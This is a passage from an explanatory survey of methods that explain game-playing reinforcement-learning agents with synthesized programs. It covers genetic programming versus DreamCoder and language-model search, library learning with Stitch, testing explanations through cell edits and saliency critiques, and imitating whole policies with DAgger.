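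The longest sequence any method reproduced was 50 steps, while complete episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, depending on the environment. A program that reproduces 50 steps covers a twentieth of the longest episodes, and the next 50 steps may require a different program.

The 2024 paper uses the maze again and adds genetic programming to the comparison. For sequences of up to 35 steps, Eberhardinger and colleagues found genetic programming less accurate than DreamCoder but more accurate than the language models. For longer sequences it was the best method, and it reproduced sequences twice as long as DreamCoder could. These results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds. Genetic programming may reproduce longer sequences partly because of its schedule. It moves on to longer sequences after ten generations, however few it has solved, while the other methods must first solve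 10%.

Genetic programming was also much faster. The paper adds up the time each method needed to get through lengths three to nine:

| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 13.67 |
| Enumeration | 208.00 |
| DreamCoder | 295.08 |
| CodeT5 | 500.66 |
| LibT5 | 533.52 |

LibT5 spent most of its time, about 427 minutes, generating random programs and training on them, a step it repeats at every length. Genetic programming has no such step, and it ran on four processor cores without the graphics card that the language models needed.

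The runtime comparison with DreamCoder needs some adjustment because the two methods used different tools to extract functions. DreamCoder spent about 137 of its 295 minutes on this step, called library learning, while genetic programming used Stitch, a newer tool that is roughly a thousand times faster. Without library learning, genetic programming took about 9 minutes and DreamCoder about 158, so genetic programming was still almost 18 times faster.

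The running times also don't show how long each method needs to reach the same accuracy. A method could move on once it had solved only 10% of the sequences, but DreamCoder kept searching until it had solved every task or run out of time. The times also cover only short sequences, where DreamCoder was more accurate. Eberhardinger and colleagues calculate that even if the genetic algorithm needed all ten generations at every length, it would take 136.7 minutes, still less than any of the other methods.

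Genetic programming looks like the best of these methods for explaining long stretches of play. For a stretch of 10 or 20 steps, DreamCoder is more likely to find a matching program, but it takes hours longer.

### Why the first two studies disagree

The workshop and conference papers used the same maze, the same kind of teacher and the same four methods, yet in the maze they rank the methods in opposite order. Neither paper explains this. Their setups differ in several ways:

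| | Workshop paper | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of `eq-obj?` | any two objects | a cell of the map and an object |
| First sequence length | 5 | 3 |
| When sequences get longer | after every round | after solving at least 10% |
| When the search ends | when a round adds no functions to the library | when the length fails to increase twice in a row |
| Random programs for training DreamCoder | 50,000 | 5,000 |
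| Steps for which each random program runs | 5 to 50 | 5 to 60 |

What follows is inference, because no experiment has changed these settings one at a time.

The new type of `eq-obj?` probably helped enumeration a great deal. In the older language, an object can come from four main sources: the constants wall, empty and goal, or a cell that `get` fetches from the map. If each source is equally likely, 9 out of 16 random comparisons are between two constants, such as a wall and a goal, and their result never changes. Enumeration tries these useless comparisons early because they are short. A particular comparison of two constants has a probability of 1/16, while a comparison of the cell ahead with a wall has a probability of 1/4 × 1/25 × 1/4 = 1/400.

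In the newer language, every comparison includes a cell, and the probability of the same test rises to 1/100. A program with one test becomes four times as probable, one with two tests 16 times, and one with three tests 64 times. CodeT5 should benefit too, since its training programs come from the same grammar, but less, because it can write a useful program without first working through the useless ones.

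The reported sequence lengths fit this explanation. The language models reached 30 steps in the workshop study. If the 50-step sequences in the conference paper came from the maze, the language models reached a little over 25 steps in that maze. In that case, their performance stayed about the same between the two studies, while enumeration and DreamCoder improved.

The rule for ending the search may have contributed. In the workshop study, a method stopped as soon as a round produced no new functions. Enumeration and DreamCoder found few functions, so they may have stopped early, while LibT5 kept finding new ones and continued. Starting with three steps instead of five would also have given the weaker methods some easy tasks to extract their first functions from.

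The number of training programs is an unlikely cause. It made no difference to DreamCoder in the workshop paper, and plain enumeration, which uses no training programs, also improved.

The workshop study's enumeration and DreamCoder searches may also have had a fault, because their programs seemed to test only (0,0). The order of enumeration does not explain this, since the uniform grammar gives (0,0) and the cell ahead the same probability. The search may have happened to try (0,0) first, found programs that worked on a few easy sequences, and then extracted functions with (0,0) built in, which made that cell more probable in every later round. A programming error is another possibility. The problem does not appear in the conference paper, where DreamCoder's programs test several different cells, including the one ahead.

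In the 2024 paper, enumeration and DreamCoder again do much better than the language models in the maze. But the paper restricts `eq-obj?` in the same way as the conference paper, so its results cannot show which change was responsible. A simple test would be to repeat the workshop experiment, changing only the type of `eq-obj?`.

*From Code to Play*, a later paper by Eberhardinger and colleagues, uses newer language models to write Python programs that play the MinAtar games for points, with no teacher to imitate. It describes the group's earlier approach as able to explain only short sub-trajectories, because that approach relied on enumerating programs in a predefined language.

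## Extracting reusable functions and reading them as the agent's concepts

The programs that match short sequences often share pieces of code, which library learning adds to the language as functions. These functions help later searches, and people can also read them. In their conference paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues use the functions to infer what concepts the agent has learned.

### Choosing functions by compression

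A new function is worth adding if it makes the whole collection shorter, including the function's own definition. Ellis and colleagues choose the library L that minimises

−log P(L) + Σ_x min_ρ [−log P(x | ρ) − log P(ρ | L)].

The negative logarithm of a probability acts as a length, because less probable code takes more bits to write down. The first term is the length of the library. For each task x, ρ ranges over rewritten versions of a program that solves it. P(x | ρ) is 1 for a program that reproduces every recorded move, so its logarithm is zero and only the length of the program when it can use the library remains.

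Here are three programs for the maze runner, where x is the patch of maze and d is the agent's direction:

```
(if (eq-obj? (get x 2 1) wall) left forward)
(if (eq-obj? (get x 2 1) wall) right forward)
(if (and (eq-obj? (get x 2 1) wall)
         (eq-direction? d direction-2)) left forward)
```

Not counting brackets, the three programs have 9, 9 and 13 symbols, or 31 in total. All three test for a wall directly ahead. In their 2024 paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues extracted this test as a function, `fn_3`. Its definition, `(eq-obj? (get x 2 1) wall)`, has six symbols, and a call to it, `(fn_3 x)`, has two. Using the function shortens the programs to 5, 5 and 9 symbols, or 25 in total with the definition. Using it n times saves 4n − 6 symbols, so it reduces the total when used at least twice.

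A more flexible function would let the caller choose the object. Its definition also has six symbols, but each call needs three, so it would save three symbols here instead of six. It would save more when the programs test the cell ahead for other objects more than a third as often as they test it for walls.

Another function in the 2024 paper, `fn_1`, takes a condition and returns left if the condition is true and forward if it is false. With both functions, the rule for turning at walls is `(fn_1 (fn_3 x))`, which has three symbols instead of nine. Under the simplified uniform grammar from earlier, its probability rises from 1/32,000 to 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/30.

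Adding functions to the library makes programs that don't use them less probable. A rule that turns right if the goal is at (1,0) uses neither function, and its probability falls from 1/32,000 to 1/75,000 because there are now more alternatives at each choice. Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of likely options at each step. A library reduces depth but increases breadth.

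### Two ways to find the functions

The wall test is easy to find because it appears in identical form in all three programs, but the shared part is often hidden. Ellis and colleagues give the example of two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from each. Both apply an operation to each element, but neither contains that idea as a separate piece of code. DreamCoder exposes it by running the rules for evaluating functions backwards, so that x + x can be rewritten as "the doubling function, applied to x". In this example there are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs, even with a limit on the number of steps. DreamCoder stores them in a structure of about a million nodes by keeping the parts they have in common only once, which takes minutes to compute.

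*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, which skips the rewriting and builds each function from the outside in. It starts with an empty hole and fills it step by step, for example with `(eq-obj? ?? ??)`, where each `??` is a new hole. Filling a hole never adds matches, so no function built from a pattern can save more than the total size of the code the pattern already matches. In the example above, `(eq-direction? ?? ??)` matches one piece of code with three symbols. The wall test saves six symbols, so once Stitch has found that test, it can discard every function that begins with `eq-direction?`.

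Bowers and colleagues found that Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder on DreamCoder's own problems and used less than a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well. Stitch needed 77 seconds and less than a gigabyte of memory to process 250 programs for building toy castles, which averaged 189 symbols each. DreamCoder found no functions in this collection or any of seven similar ones, even with hours of running time and 256 gigabytes of memory. DreamCoder had the same problem on a smaller scale in the maze. For sequences of three steps, its library step took 54 minutes, and Eberhardinger and colleagues had to limit it to 50 programs to keep it from running out of memory. Stitch took 35 seconds on the programs from genetic programming.

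Stitch compares code only as written, which limits the functions it can find. Bowers and colleagues point out that it cannot find a doubling function in 2 × 8 and 7 × 2, because it does not treat 7 × 2 as equivalent to 2 × 7. It also misses some functions that take other functions as inputs. When they combined a version of Stitch with one step of DreamCoder's rewriting, the combination found all five such functions in their test in under an hour, while DreamCoder took about two and a half days.

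### The libraries

The two 2023 papers report these numbers of extracted functions:

| Paper and environment | Enumeration | DreamCoder | LibT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper, maze | 3 | 7 | 114 |
| Conference paper, maze | not reported | 17 | 27 |
| Conference paper, Asterix | not reported | 4 | 8 |
| Conference paper, Space Invaders | not reported | 15 | 23 |

In the conference paper, DreamCoder's maze library is deeply nested, and one function, `f10`, uses seven earlier ones. This makes programs short, but to understand `f10`, a reader has to work through the other seven, none of which has a meaningful name. LibT5's maze library is larger but flatter. Eberhardinger and colleagues attribute the small Asterix libraries to the game's difficulty.

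The library of 114 functions contains far fewer than 114 ideas. The appendix of the workshop paper prints them as `f0` to `f114`, which is actually 115, and 29 of these are complete programs for the same rule: turn left if there is a wall ahead, otherwise go forward. Three of them are:

```
f35   (if (eq-obj? wall (get x 2 1)) left forward)
f66   (if (eq-obj? (f1 x) wall) left forward)
f13   (if (not (eq-obj? wall (get x 2 1))) forward left)
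```

Here `f1` fetches the cell ahead. Another 19 functions go forward if the cell ahead is empty and otherwise turn left. The only difference from the first 29 is that these 19 turn away from the goal when it is directly ahead. These two rules cover 48 of the 115 functions.

Eberhardinger and colleagues attribute the duplicates to how LibT5 searches. Many of the correct programs its language model generates are equivalent, whereas enumeration stops after five programs. DreamCoder's rewriting cannot merge the duplicates because the rules for evaluating functions do not include the equivalence of "a equals b" and "b equals a", or the fact that negating a condition with `not` and swapping the two actions leaves the result unchanged. The later maze language fixes the order of the inputs to `eq-obj?`, which removes one source of duplicates and may partly explain why LibT5's library shrank to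 27 functions.

### When a library makes the search worse

The library made CodeT5 less accurate in both arcade games. Eberhardinger and colleagues attribute this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old ability as it learns something new. LibT5 retrains whenever the library grows, and it can then fail on sequences it had solved before. They suggest giving complicated functions a lower probability so that the random training programs stay simple.

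Duplicates could make this worse. Suppose the 29 versions of the wall rule are added to a language that has four ways to produce an action, and all 33 are equally likely to be chosen. About 88% of random programs would then consist only of the wall rule, leaving few other examples to train a model on. LibT5 was still the best method in the workshop study despite its duplicates, but that study used only the maze, where turning at walls reproduces many of the sequences.

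In the 2024 paper, the library improved the accuracy of genetic programming by almost 10% on the shortest sequences and usually helped up to a length of 80 steps, but reduced accuracy on longer sequences. Eberhardinger and colleagues had already restricted the library to five functions, or to functions with fewer than ten parts. Without a limit on the number of functions, the search did not reach 45 steps.

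They suggest that the functions act as shortcuts to programs that are fairly good but hard to improve. This is plausible because a mutation can change the 2 in `(eq-obj? (get x 2 1) wall)` to a 1 to test a different cell. `(fn_3 x)` has no coordinates to change, so the search has to replace the whole function and build the new test from scratch. They also suggest that functions from the first rounds may come from false explanations that test irrelevant cells. Such functions would stay in the language after the sequences had become too long for them to work.

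A system can also build a large library of functions that its later programs rarely use. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems in which language models build libraries for mathematics. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in a second proof in the published solutions. TroVE successfully reused its functions three times in 3,201 questions. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues prevented TroVE from reusing functions, its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested. A follow-up study, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), concludes that LEGO-Prover's lemmas are too specific to use in other problems.

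The maze libraries are less prone to this because compression extracts only code that already recurs in existing programs. That code may still not be useful in new programs, and Eberhardinger and colleagues report how many functions they extracted but not how often later programs call each one.

### Are these the agent's concepts?

The 2024 paper concludes that the library's functions "represent high-level concepts the agent has learned". This is a reasonable argument, since the functions come only from programs that reproduced the agent's moves, and code that recurs across many recordings is less likely to be an accident than a single program that fits one. However, code can also recur because the language requires it, because the search is biased toward it, or because every agent in a maze faces the same walls.

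The workshop study shows how much the extracted functions depend on the search method. The libraries from enumeration and DreamCoder look up only one fixed cell, (0,0), while LibT5's functions mostly use the cell ahead. All three methods imitated the same agent, so the difference cannot come from the agent's concepts. Someone who saw only DreamCoder's library might have concluded that the agent navigates by a cell two places to its left.

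Other functions result from the structure of the language. In the 2024 paper, the first function Stitch extracted, `fn_0`, fetches a cell and compares it with an object. Every object comparison in that language has to include a cell, so almost any program that compares objects contains this code. A library built from random programs would very probably include `fn_0` too.

`fn_3`, which tests for a wall directly ahead, is more informative. Only about 1% of random comparisons make this test, so its selection must reflect something in the recordings. But it may simply reflect the maze, because moving forward into a wall achieves nothing and any agent that reaches the exit has to turn at walls, whatever else it has learned.

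None of the functions in the workshop paper's three libraries uses the action "right", although mazes bend both ways and random programs would use "right" as often as "left". The agent's three left turns in the earlier five-step recording fit the same pattern. This preference for left turns is a habit rather than a concept, but it seems to come from this particular agent and is the best candidate for one of its traits.

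Several controls could separate these sources. The easiest is to extract a library from random programs, without an agent, which would show what the language contributes. The number of random programs has to match the number used for the agent, because in 50,000 random programs even a rare test recurs often enough to justify defining it as a function. To measure what the maze contributes, researchers could train several agents with different random seeds or rewards and run the same search on each. An untrained network would be a weaker comparison, because it may repeat one action regardless of its surroundings and leave little to extract. Applying the method to a hand-written maze runner would test whether it can recover a known rule.

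Comparing the libraries by eye would be unreliable with so many duplicates. Compression offers a better measure. Let P_A be new programs fitted to agent A, and let L_A and L_B be libraries from agents A and B. The advantage of A's own library is then

cost(P_A written with L_B) − cost(P_A written with L_A).

If this difference is no larger than the difference between two libraries built from separate recordings of agent A, the library is not specific to the agent. Bowers and colleagues already test libraries on programs not used to build them, so the tools for this comparison exist.

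Eberhardinger and colleagues report none of these controls, and nobody else seems to have run them on a library of program functions. Research on language models suggests that they matter. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that a popular tool for extracting readable features often scored about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

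In the closest experiment on game-like agents, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents to deliver shelves in a grid warehouse and learned logical rules from the agents' recorded behaviour at different stages of training. Under one rule, for example, an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and there is a shelf to collect at most one cell to the north. The share of the agents' actions that the rules implied rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, averaged over ten random seeds.

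The language and the rule learner stayed the same throughout, so the increase must reflect changes in the agents' behaviour, including the situations they got into. The maze libraries lack this kind of evidence. But even at the end, the rules failed to imply about 70% of the actions. The measure is also lenient, because it does not penalise rules that imply several actions at once.

In a separate driving task, Veronese and colleagues compared the rules from each stage of training with the final ones, measuring the overlap in both their wording and the actions they implied. The wording kept changing, while the implied actions settled more steadily. It is therefore risky to infer an agent's concepts from a rule's exact wording, even when the behaviour it describes is stable. The researchers also chose the vocabulary themselves, including the predicates for shelves, goals and other agents, so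 finding out whether the agents divide up the warehouse in the same way would require looking inside the networks.

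## Reading one decision from a program and testing the explanation

A library summarises many programs, but people often want to know why the agent made one decision, such as turning left at a particular spot. To explain such a decision, Eberhardinger and colleagues run a program on a single observation, log every function call with its inputs, and colour the grid cells that the program fetches. The reader gets a picture of the maze with a few yellow cells and a record of what the program did with each.

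### Tracing one decision

The conference paper prints a program that reproduces 24 consecutive moves of the maze runner. DreamCoder found it, and with the library function `f5` it has only 10 symbols. Written out in the original language, it has 33:

```
(if (eq-obj? (get x 2 1)
             (if (and (eq-obj? (get x 2 1) empty)
                      (eq-obj? (get x 0 3)
                               (if (eq-direction? d direction-3) goal empty)))
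                 (get-game-obj (get x 1 0))
                 wall))
    left forward)
```

We can run it on the fourth observation of the earlier five-step example, where the agent faces direction-1:

```
#####
#####
A....
##.##
...#.
```

| Step | What the program evaluates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the agent facing direction-3? | No, so (0,3) has to be empty |
| 2 | Is (0,3) empty? | No, it is a wall |
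| 3 | Is (2,1), the cell ahead, empty, and did step 2 succeed? | No, because step 2 failed |
| 4 | What should the cell ahead be compared with? | A wall |
| 5 | Is the cell ahead a wall? | No, so go forward |

The picture for this move would show (0,3) and (2,1) in yellow. It would leave out (1,0), the cell on the agent's left, because the program fetches that cell only when step 3 succeeds.

A yellow cell may have had no effect on the move. If there is a wall ahead, this program turns left whatever (0,3) contains, but (0,3) is still yellow because the program fetched it. To find out which cells matter, a reader has to work through the logic, which in plain English is:

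1. If there is a wall ahead, turn left.
2. If the cell ahead, the cell on the left and (0,3) are all empty, turn left. (When the agent faces direction-3, (0,3) has to be the exit instead.)
3. Otherwise, go forward.

### Is this a sensible reason?

The first rule is sensible. The second applies only where the way is open both ahead and to the left, and its decision depends on a distant cell, (0,3), which is three columns ahead of the agent and two rows to its left. That cell touches neither opening, and whether it is a wall is little guide to where the exit is. The exception for direction-3 is even harder to justify, since a junction works the same regardless of the direction the agent faces.

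The second rule is probably there because the first was not enough. In DreamCoder's library, "turn left at a wall, otherwise go forward" takes only three symbols. The search tries likely programs first, so it presumably tried this one and rejected it because it did not match all 24 moves. If so, the agent must have turned left at least once when the way ahead was open.

A program without memory has trouble reproducing such a turn. After the agent turns left at a junction, the corridor it came from is on its left, so the way is again open both ahead and to the left. A rule that used only those two cells would turn left again. The program must also check another cell that differs before and after the turn, and (0,3) may just have been one that did in this recording. The network has a memory, so it could keep track of having just turned. If this guess is right, the yellow cell at (0,3) makes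 up for the program's lack of memory and is unrelated to what the network used.

### Correct moves, wrong cells

The clearest failures are the (0,0) programs that enumeration and DreamCoder found in the workshop study by Eberhardinger and colleagues. These programs reproduced recorded moves without a mistake, as did the language models' programs that checked the cell ahead.

The five-step example shows how this can happen. In the second and third steps, (0,0) was empty, the cell ahead was a wall, and the agent turned left. In the last two, (0,0) was a wall, the cell ahead was empty, and the agent went forward. So "turn left if (0,0) is empty, otherwise go forward" reproduces all four moves, and so does the rule about a wall ahead. Only the first move distinguishes the two rules, because the agent turned left even though (0,0) was a wall.

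A program can also check the cell ahead and still give a poor reason. The workshop paper illustrates its method with a program that compares the cell ahead with (3,2), which is two columns ahead and one row to the right. If both cells contain the same kind of object, the program turns left. Otherwise it goes forward. In one picture both cells are empty, so the program turns left although nothing is in the way. It would also walk into a wall whenever the wall was directly ahead and (3,2) was empty.

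Because of this risk, Eberhardinger and colleagues consider programs for longer sequences more reliable. In 2024, they asked how to assess whether such an explanation is correct, and left the question to future work.

### How often luck is enough

The earlier calculation for random guessing supports their preference for longer sequences. The chance that at least one of 100 candidates reproduces n moves is 1 − (1 − 1/3ⁿ)¹⁰⁰, which falls from 98% for three moves to 0.2% for ten. Ten matching moves are weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because chance matches are more likely with real recordings and real programs.

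Agents do not use all actions equally often. Suppose the maze runner goes forward three quarters of the time and turns left the rest of the time, and the candidate programs pick moves at random in the same proportions. Each candidate then has a 0.75⁸ × 0.25² ≈ 0.6% chance of reproducing a particular sequence of eight forward moves and two left turns, and the chance that at least one of 100 candidates does so is 47%. For ten forward moves in a row, that chance is 99.7%. A program that always goes forward would also reproduce those ten moves, without explaining why the agent made them.

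The moves of a real program are also correlated from step to step. A program that tests one cell makes the same move whenever that cell has the same content, so a long walk down a corridor may provide only one independent check of the program. Of the 675 programs with a single cell test, 20 reproduce the last three moves of the five-step example, 10 reproduce the last four, and 6 reproduce all five. If each move were chosen at random, the expected counts would be about 25, 8 and 3, so twice as many programs match all five moves as random choice predicts.

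The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence a match provides. A match over 24 moves with turns at several junctions is much better evidence than a match over 24 moves with one bend.

### More of the agent's play

The easiest test is to record the agent's next move. Six programs fit all five moves so far. Two test the cell ahead, two test (4,1) and two test (4,4). The fifth move, a step forward, shifts the patch by one column, so we can work out most of the sixth observation. The cell ahead will be empty and (4,1) will be a wall. The programs that test the cell ahead predict another step forward, and the ones that test (4,1) predict a left turn, so the sixth move would eliminate at least one of these pairs. A right turn, into the opening that will be on the agent's right, would eliminate all six programs.

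The next test is to run the program, unchanged, on new episodes in other mazes. The accuracy formula in the 2023 papers does not include this test. New episodes expose coincidences specific to one maze, but not those built into the game. Measuring agreement over whole episodes also raises a problem that belongs under copying whole policies, because the program and the agent can end up in different places.

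Some real agents resemble the imagined Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle. They rely on a coincidence of this second kind, which is that the game always moves that paddle towards the height of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, but which estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Normal games might not reveal this, however many are played.

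The third test is to list all the short programs that fit and check whether they support the same reason. In the example, six programs fit, but only two test the cell ahead, which is the sensible reason. Under the weighting that Jha and colleagues use, which favours short programs and good predictions, all six would get equal weight because they are equally long and get all five moves right. The sensible reason would therefore get only a third of the weight. If every program that fit had tested the cell ahead, the explanation would have been much stronger, at least among reasons that the language can express. Enumeration, with its limit of five programs per task, would have missed at least one of the six.

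A list of rival programs also shows which observations to try next, since the useful ones are those for which the programs choose different actions. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) measured how much such experiments help in *RevengeBench*. They had twelve language models reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs from their behaviour. The models could watch games and, in the main condition, write opponents designed to provoke informative moves. GPT-5, the best model in the main comparison, removed 72% of the difference in behaviour between a simple starting program and the target, and the weakest removed 34%.

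In a comparison of four of the models, designing opponents improved the reconstruction in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average gain was small for GPT-5 and close to zero for two of the others. Weaker models often wrote opponents that did nothing. The experiments helped most when they were well designed, and just watching games was already quite informative. A researcher studying a maze runner has a much easier job, because they can put any observation into the network directly, while an opponent can only steer a game towards an informative situation.

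### Changing a cell

All the tests so far compare moves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a sentence describing a language model's internal state can contain enough information to reconstruct the state and still be false about what the state does. It also argues that researchers can test the description by changing the state and observing the model's response. The same distinction applies to a maze program, where the equivalent test is to change a cell and run the network again.

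Here is what three programs predict when we edit the fourth observation:

| Edit | Wall-ahead rule | Rule that tests (4,1) | 24-step program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | forward | forward | forward |
| Wall at (2,1) | left | forward | left |
| Wall at (4,1) | forward | left | forward |
| (0,3) emptied | forward | forward | forward |
| (1,0) emptied | forward | forward | forward |
| (0,3) and (1,0) emptied | forward | forward | left |

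The first edit to try is at a highlighted cell. If a wall at (2,1) makes the network turn left, that supports the first and third programs and counts against the second. The move has to match the program's prediction, because a right turn would show only that the cell matters.

The second edit changes a cell that is not highlighted. If the network's move changes, the program has left out something the network uses. The patch has 24 cells besides the agent's own, so switching each one in turn between wall and empty gives 24 edited observations per step, or 576 for the 24-step recording. A computer could run these through the network very quickly, but Eberhardinger and colleagues do not report doing so in any of the three papers.

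However, changing one cell at a time can miss a great deal. The 24-step program differs from the simple rule only in the last row of the table, which changes two cells at once, including one that isn't highlighted. Similarly, if a network turns left when either of two cells is a wall, and both are walls, changing only one has no effect even though the network uses both. Testing every pair of cells takes 276 edited observations per step, which is practical for a patch this small.

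### What happened when researchers tested saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, which examined saliency maps for Atari agents. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used such maps, and only three of the claims came with additional or more direct evidence. They then tested three hypotheses by changing the game state and checking whether the maps changed as the hypotheses implied.

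The map highlighted the tunnel in Breakout, a gap in the brick wall that lets the ball reach the top, which seemed to support the hypothesis that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened on one side of the screen and strengthened on the other. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended on the tunnel's position, so it was not evidence that the agent had a general skill at aiming for tunnels.

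In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change reduced the agent's reward, by differing amounts, while the highlighting changed little. The agent therefore depended on the score display, but the maps showed almost nothing about how changing the display would affect its play. The third hypothesis, that the agent watches enemies more closely when they are near, also failed, because moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on how strongly the maps highlighted them.

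Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish them. This applies even more strongly to the yellow cells, because they come from a separate program that made the same moves, while a saliency map is at least calculated from the network's own outputs.

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes individual neurons with combinations of readable conditions, then tests the descriptions by changing the variables in those conditions. It reports positive results. In one case, a neuron responded to a high total in the player's hand in a card game. Lowering the total from 20 to 14 switched the neuron off, and the agent took another card instead of stopping. This is better evidence than a replay test, but any competent player would make the same change, so the result supports many explanations.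 An edit is most informative when rival explanations predict different moves.

A control also helps test an explanation. *D'BEAST* (2026) explains why a driving agent preferred one action to another by pointing to bad experiences in its training log. The test removes those experiences and checks whether the agent now chooses the other action. As a control, it then removes the same number of unrelated bad experiences, which should leave the decision unchanged. For the maze runner, researchers could compare how often the network's move changes when they edit highlighted cells and when they edit other cells. They would match the two groups for distance from the agent, because nearby cells probably matter more whether or not they are highlighted.

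### Edits that confuse the agent

An edit can also change an agent's move simply because it makes the observation strange. Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring or masking pixels produces images the game could never show, and the network's behaviour on them may mean little. They therefore change the state of the game and let the game draw the screen. The last edit in the table has a similar problem. The top two rows of that patch are solid wall, probably the outer edge of the maze, so emptying (1,0) opens a hole in it. An edit at a real junction would be better.

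Memory also complicates edits to the maze runner's observations. The agent can see a wall from several cells away, so its memory may already contain the wall by the time it gets there. If a researcher deletes the wall only from the current observation, that observation will contradict the network's memory. Atrey and colleagues say that their method would not work well for repeated edits when an agent has memory. Changing the maze before the episode starts avoids the contradiction, but the agent may then take a different route and never reach the decision in question.

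Mirroring the whole maze is one edit that keeps everything consistent. An agent with no preference for either side should then take the same route with left and right swapped. If it still makes three left turns where one right turn would do, the habit comes from the agent, not from the shape of that maze.

For Pong, Blüml and colleagues solved the problem by changing the game's memory while it ran. In one version, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball but breaks the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle. They report that changing or hiding the opponent made agents play worse, which a program that followed the ball would not have predicted.

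### Different networks with identical behaviour

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can verify an explanation without independent knowledge of how the system works. They have rebuilt the Atari console as software in which every operation is known, so that researchers can check explanation methods against it. Researchers have no such knowledge of a trained agent. They can still refute a program by editing an observation and showing that the agent does not act as the program predicts, but more than one explanation may pass every behavioural test.

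Several models can make the same predictions while relying on different features, which is called the Rashomon effect. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) study this effect in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained 100 networks to copy the same expert in a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Instead of sampling episodes, Gross and colleagues used a formal verification tool to work out every state each network could reach and the action it took there. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically.

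A program that matched one of these 82 networks in every reachable state would match all of them, so it could not explain any difference between them. Gross and colleagues compared the networks using saliency scores and found that the ranking of features varied. For example, fuel came second in some networks, while the taxi's horizontal position came second in others. Given what Atrey and colleagues found, these rankings are weak evidence on their own.

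The results from changing the task are more convincing. Gross and colleagues tested five of the networks on more than five jobs. With six jobs, three still always succeeded, while the other two succeeded with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.875. With seven jobs, the five probabilities were 0, 1, 0, 0.176 and 0.94. A program fitted to the five-job task would have made the same predictions for all five networks, and their earlier behaviour could not have shown which of them it would get wrong.

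## Copying a whole policy into a program

A program that reproduces 50 recorded moves may not work anywhere else. To copy a whole policy, a single program has to choose an action in every state that comes up in play. Most researchers who attempt this fit a decision tree, which is a program made entirely of nested `if`s, instead of searching through free-form programs. The usual fitting algorithm, CART, tries each feature of the state with each possible threshold, keeps the test that best separates the policy's actions, and then does the same within each branch. It never reconsiders a test, so it is fast but can miss a smaller tree. The resulting tree also depends heavily on the training examples.

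### Why the teacher's own episodes are not enough

The obvious approach is to fit a tree to many recorded episodes of the teacher, but the copy can fail in situations those episodes do not cover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested this kind of copying on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a simple controller learned to steer from a human's laps around a track floating in space. Recording more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all very similar and did not show it how to recover from its mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The copy sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and got stuck.

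Suppose a program makes a mistake in 1% of the states that the teacher visits. If it always recovered immediately, it would make one mistake in 100 steps on average. But if the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states where it gets everything wrong, the expected number of mistakes is

Σ_{t=1}^{100} (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37.

If the program has an error rate of ε on the states the teacher visits, its total loss over an episode of T steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε, assuming a loss of at most 1 per step. Doubling the episode's length can therefore quadruple this gap.

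### Asking the teacher what it would do

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Let the teacher play, and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a program to these examples.
3. Let the program play. In every state it reaches, ask the teacher which action it would choose, and record the answer.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new program to the whole collection.
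5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the program that does best in a final test.

In the earlier maze example, a program turned left at a right-hand bend and walked back to the start. DAgger would record the teacher's choice at the bend and in every state on the way back, so the next program would have examples of how to turn around.

With one lap of new data per round, DAgger produced a kart controller that no longer fell off the track by round 15, while a rival method's controller still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Mario, the best version of DAgger let the teacher make some of the moves in the early rounds, which kept Mario from getting stuck in one place and filling the data with nearly identical states.

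Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the programs earns at most about uTε less reward than the teacher. ε is the lowest average error rate that any allowed program could achieve on the states collected, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards. In a maze, a wrong turn may add only a few steps, so u is small, but in Asterix touching an enemy ends the game, so u can be large. The proof also requires a learning algorithm with guarantees that decision trees do not have, so it does not cover DAgger with trees, although DAgger is still a sensible method for them.

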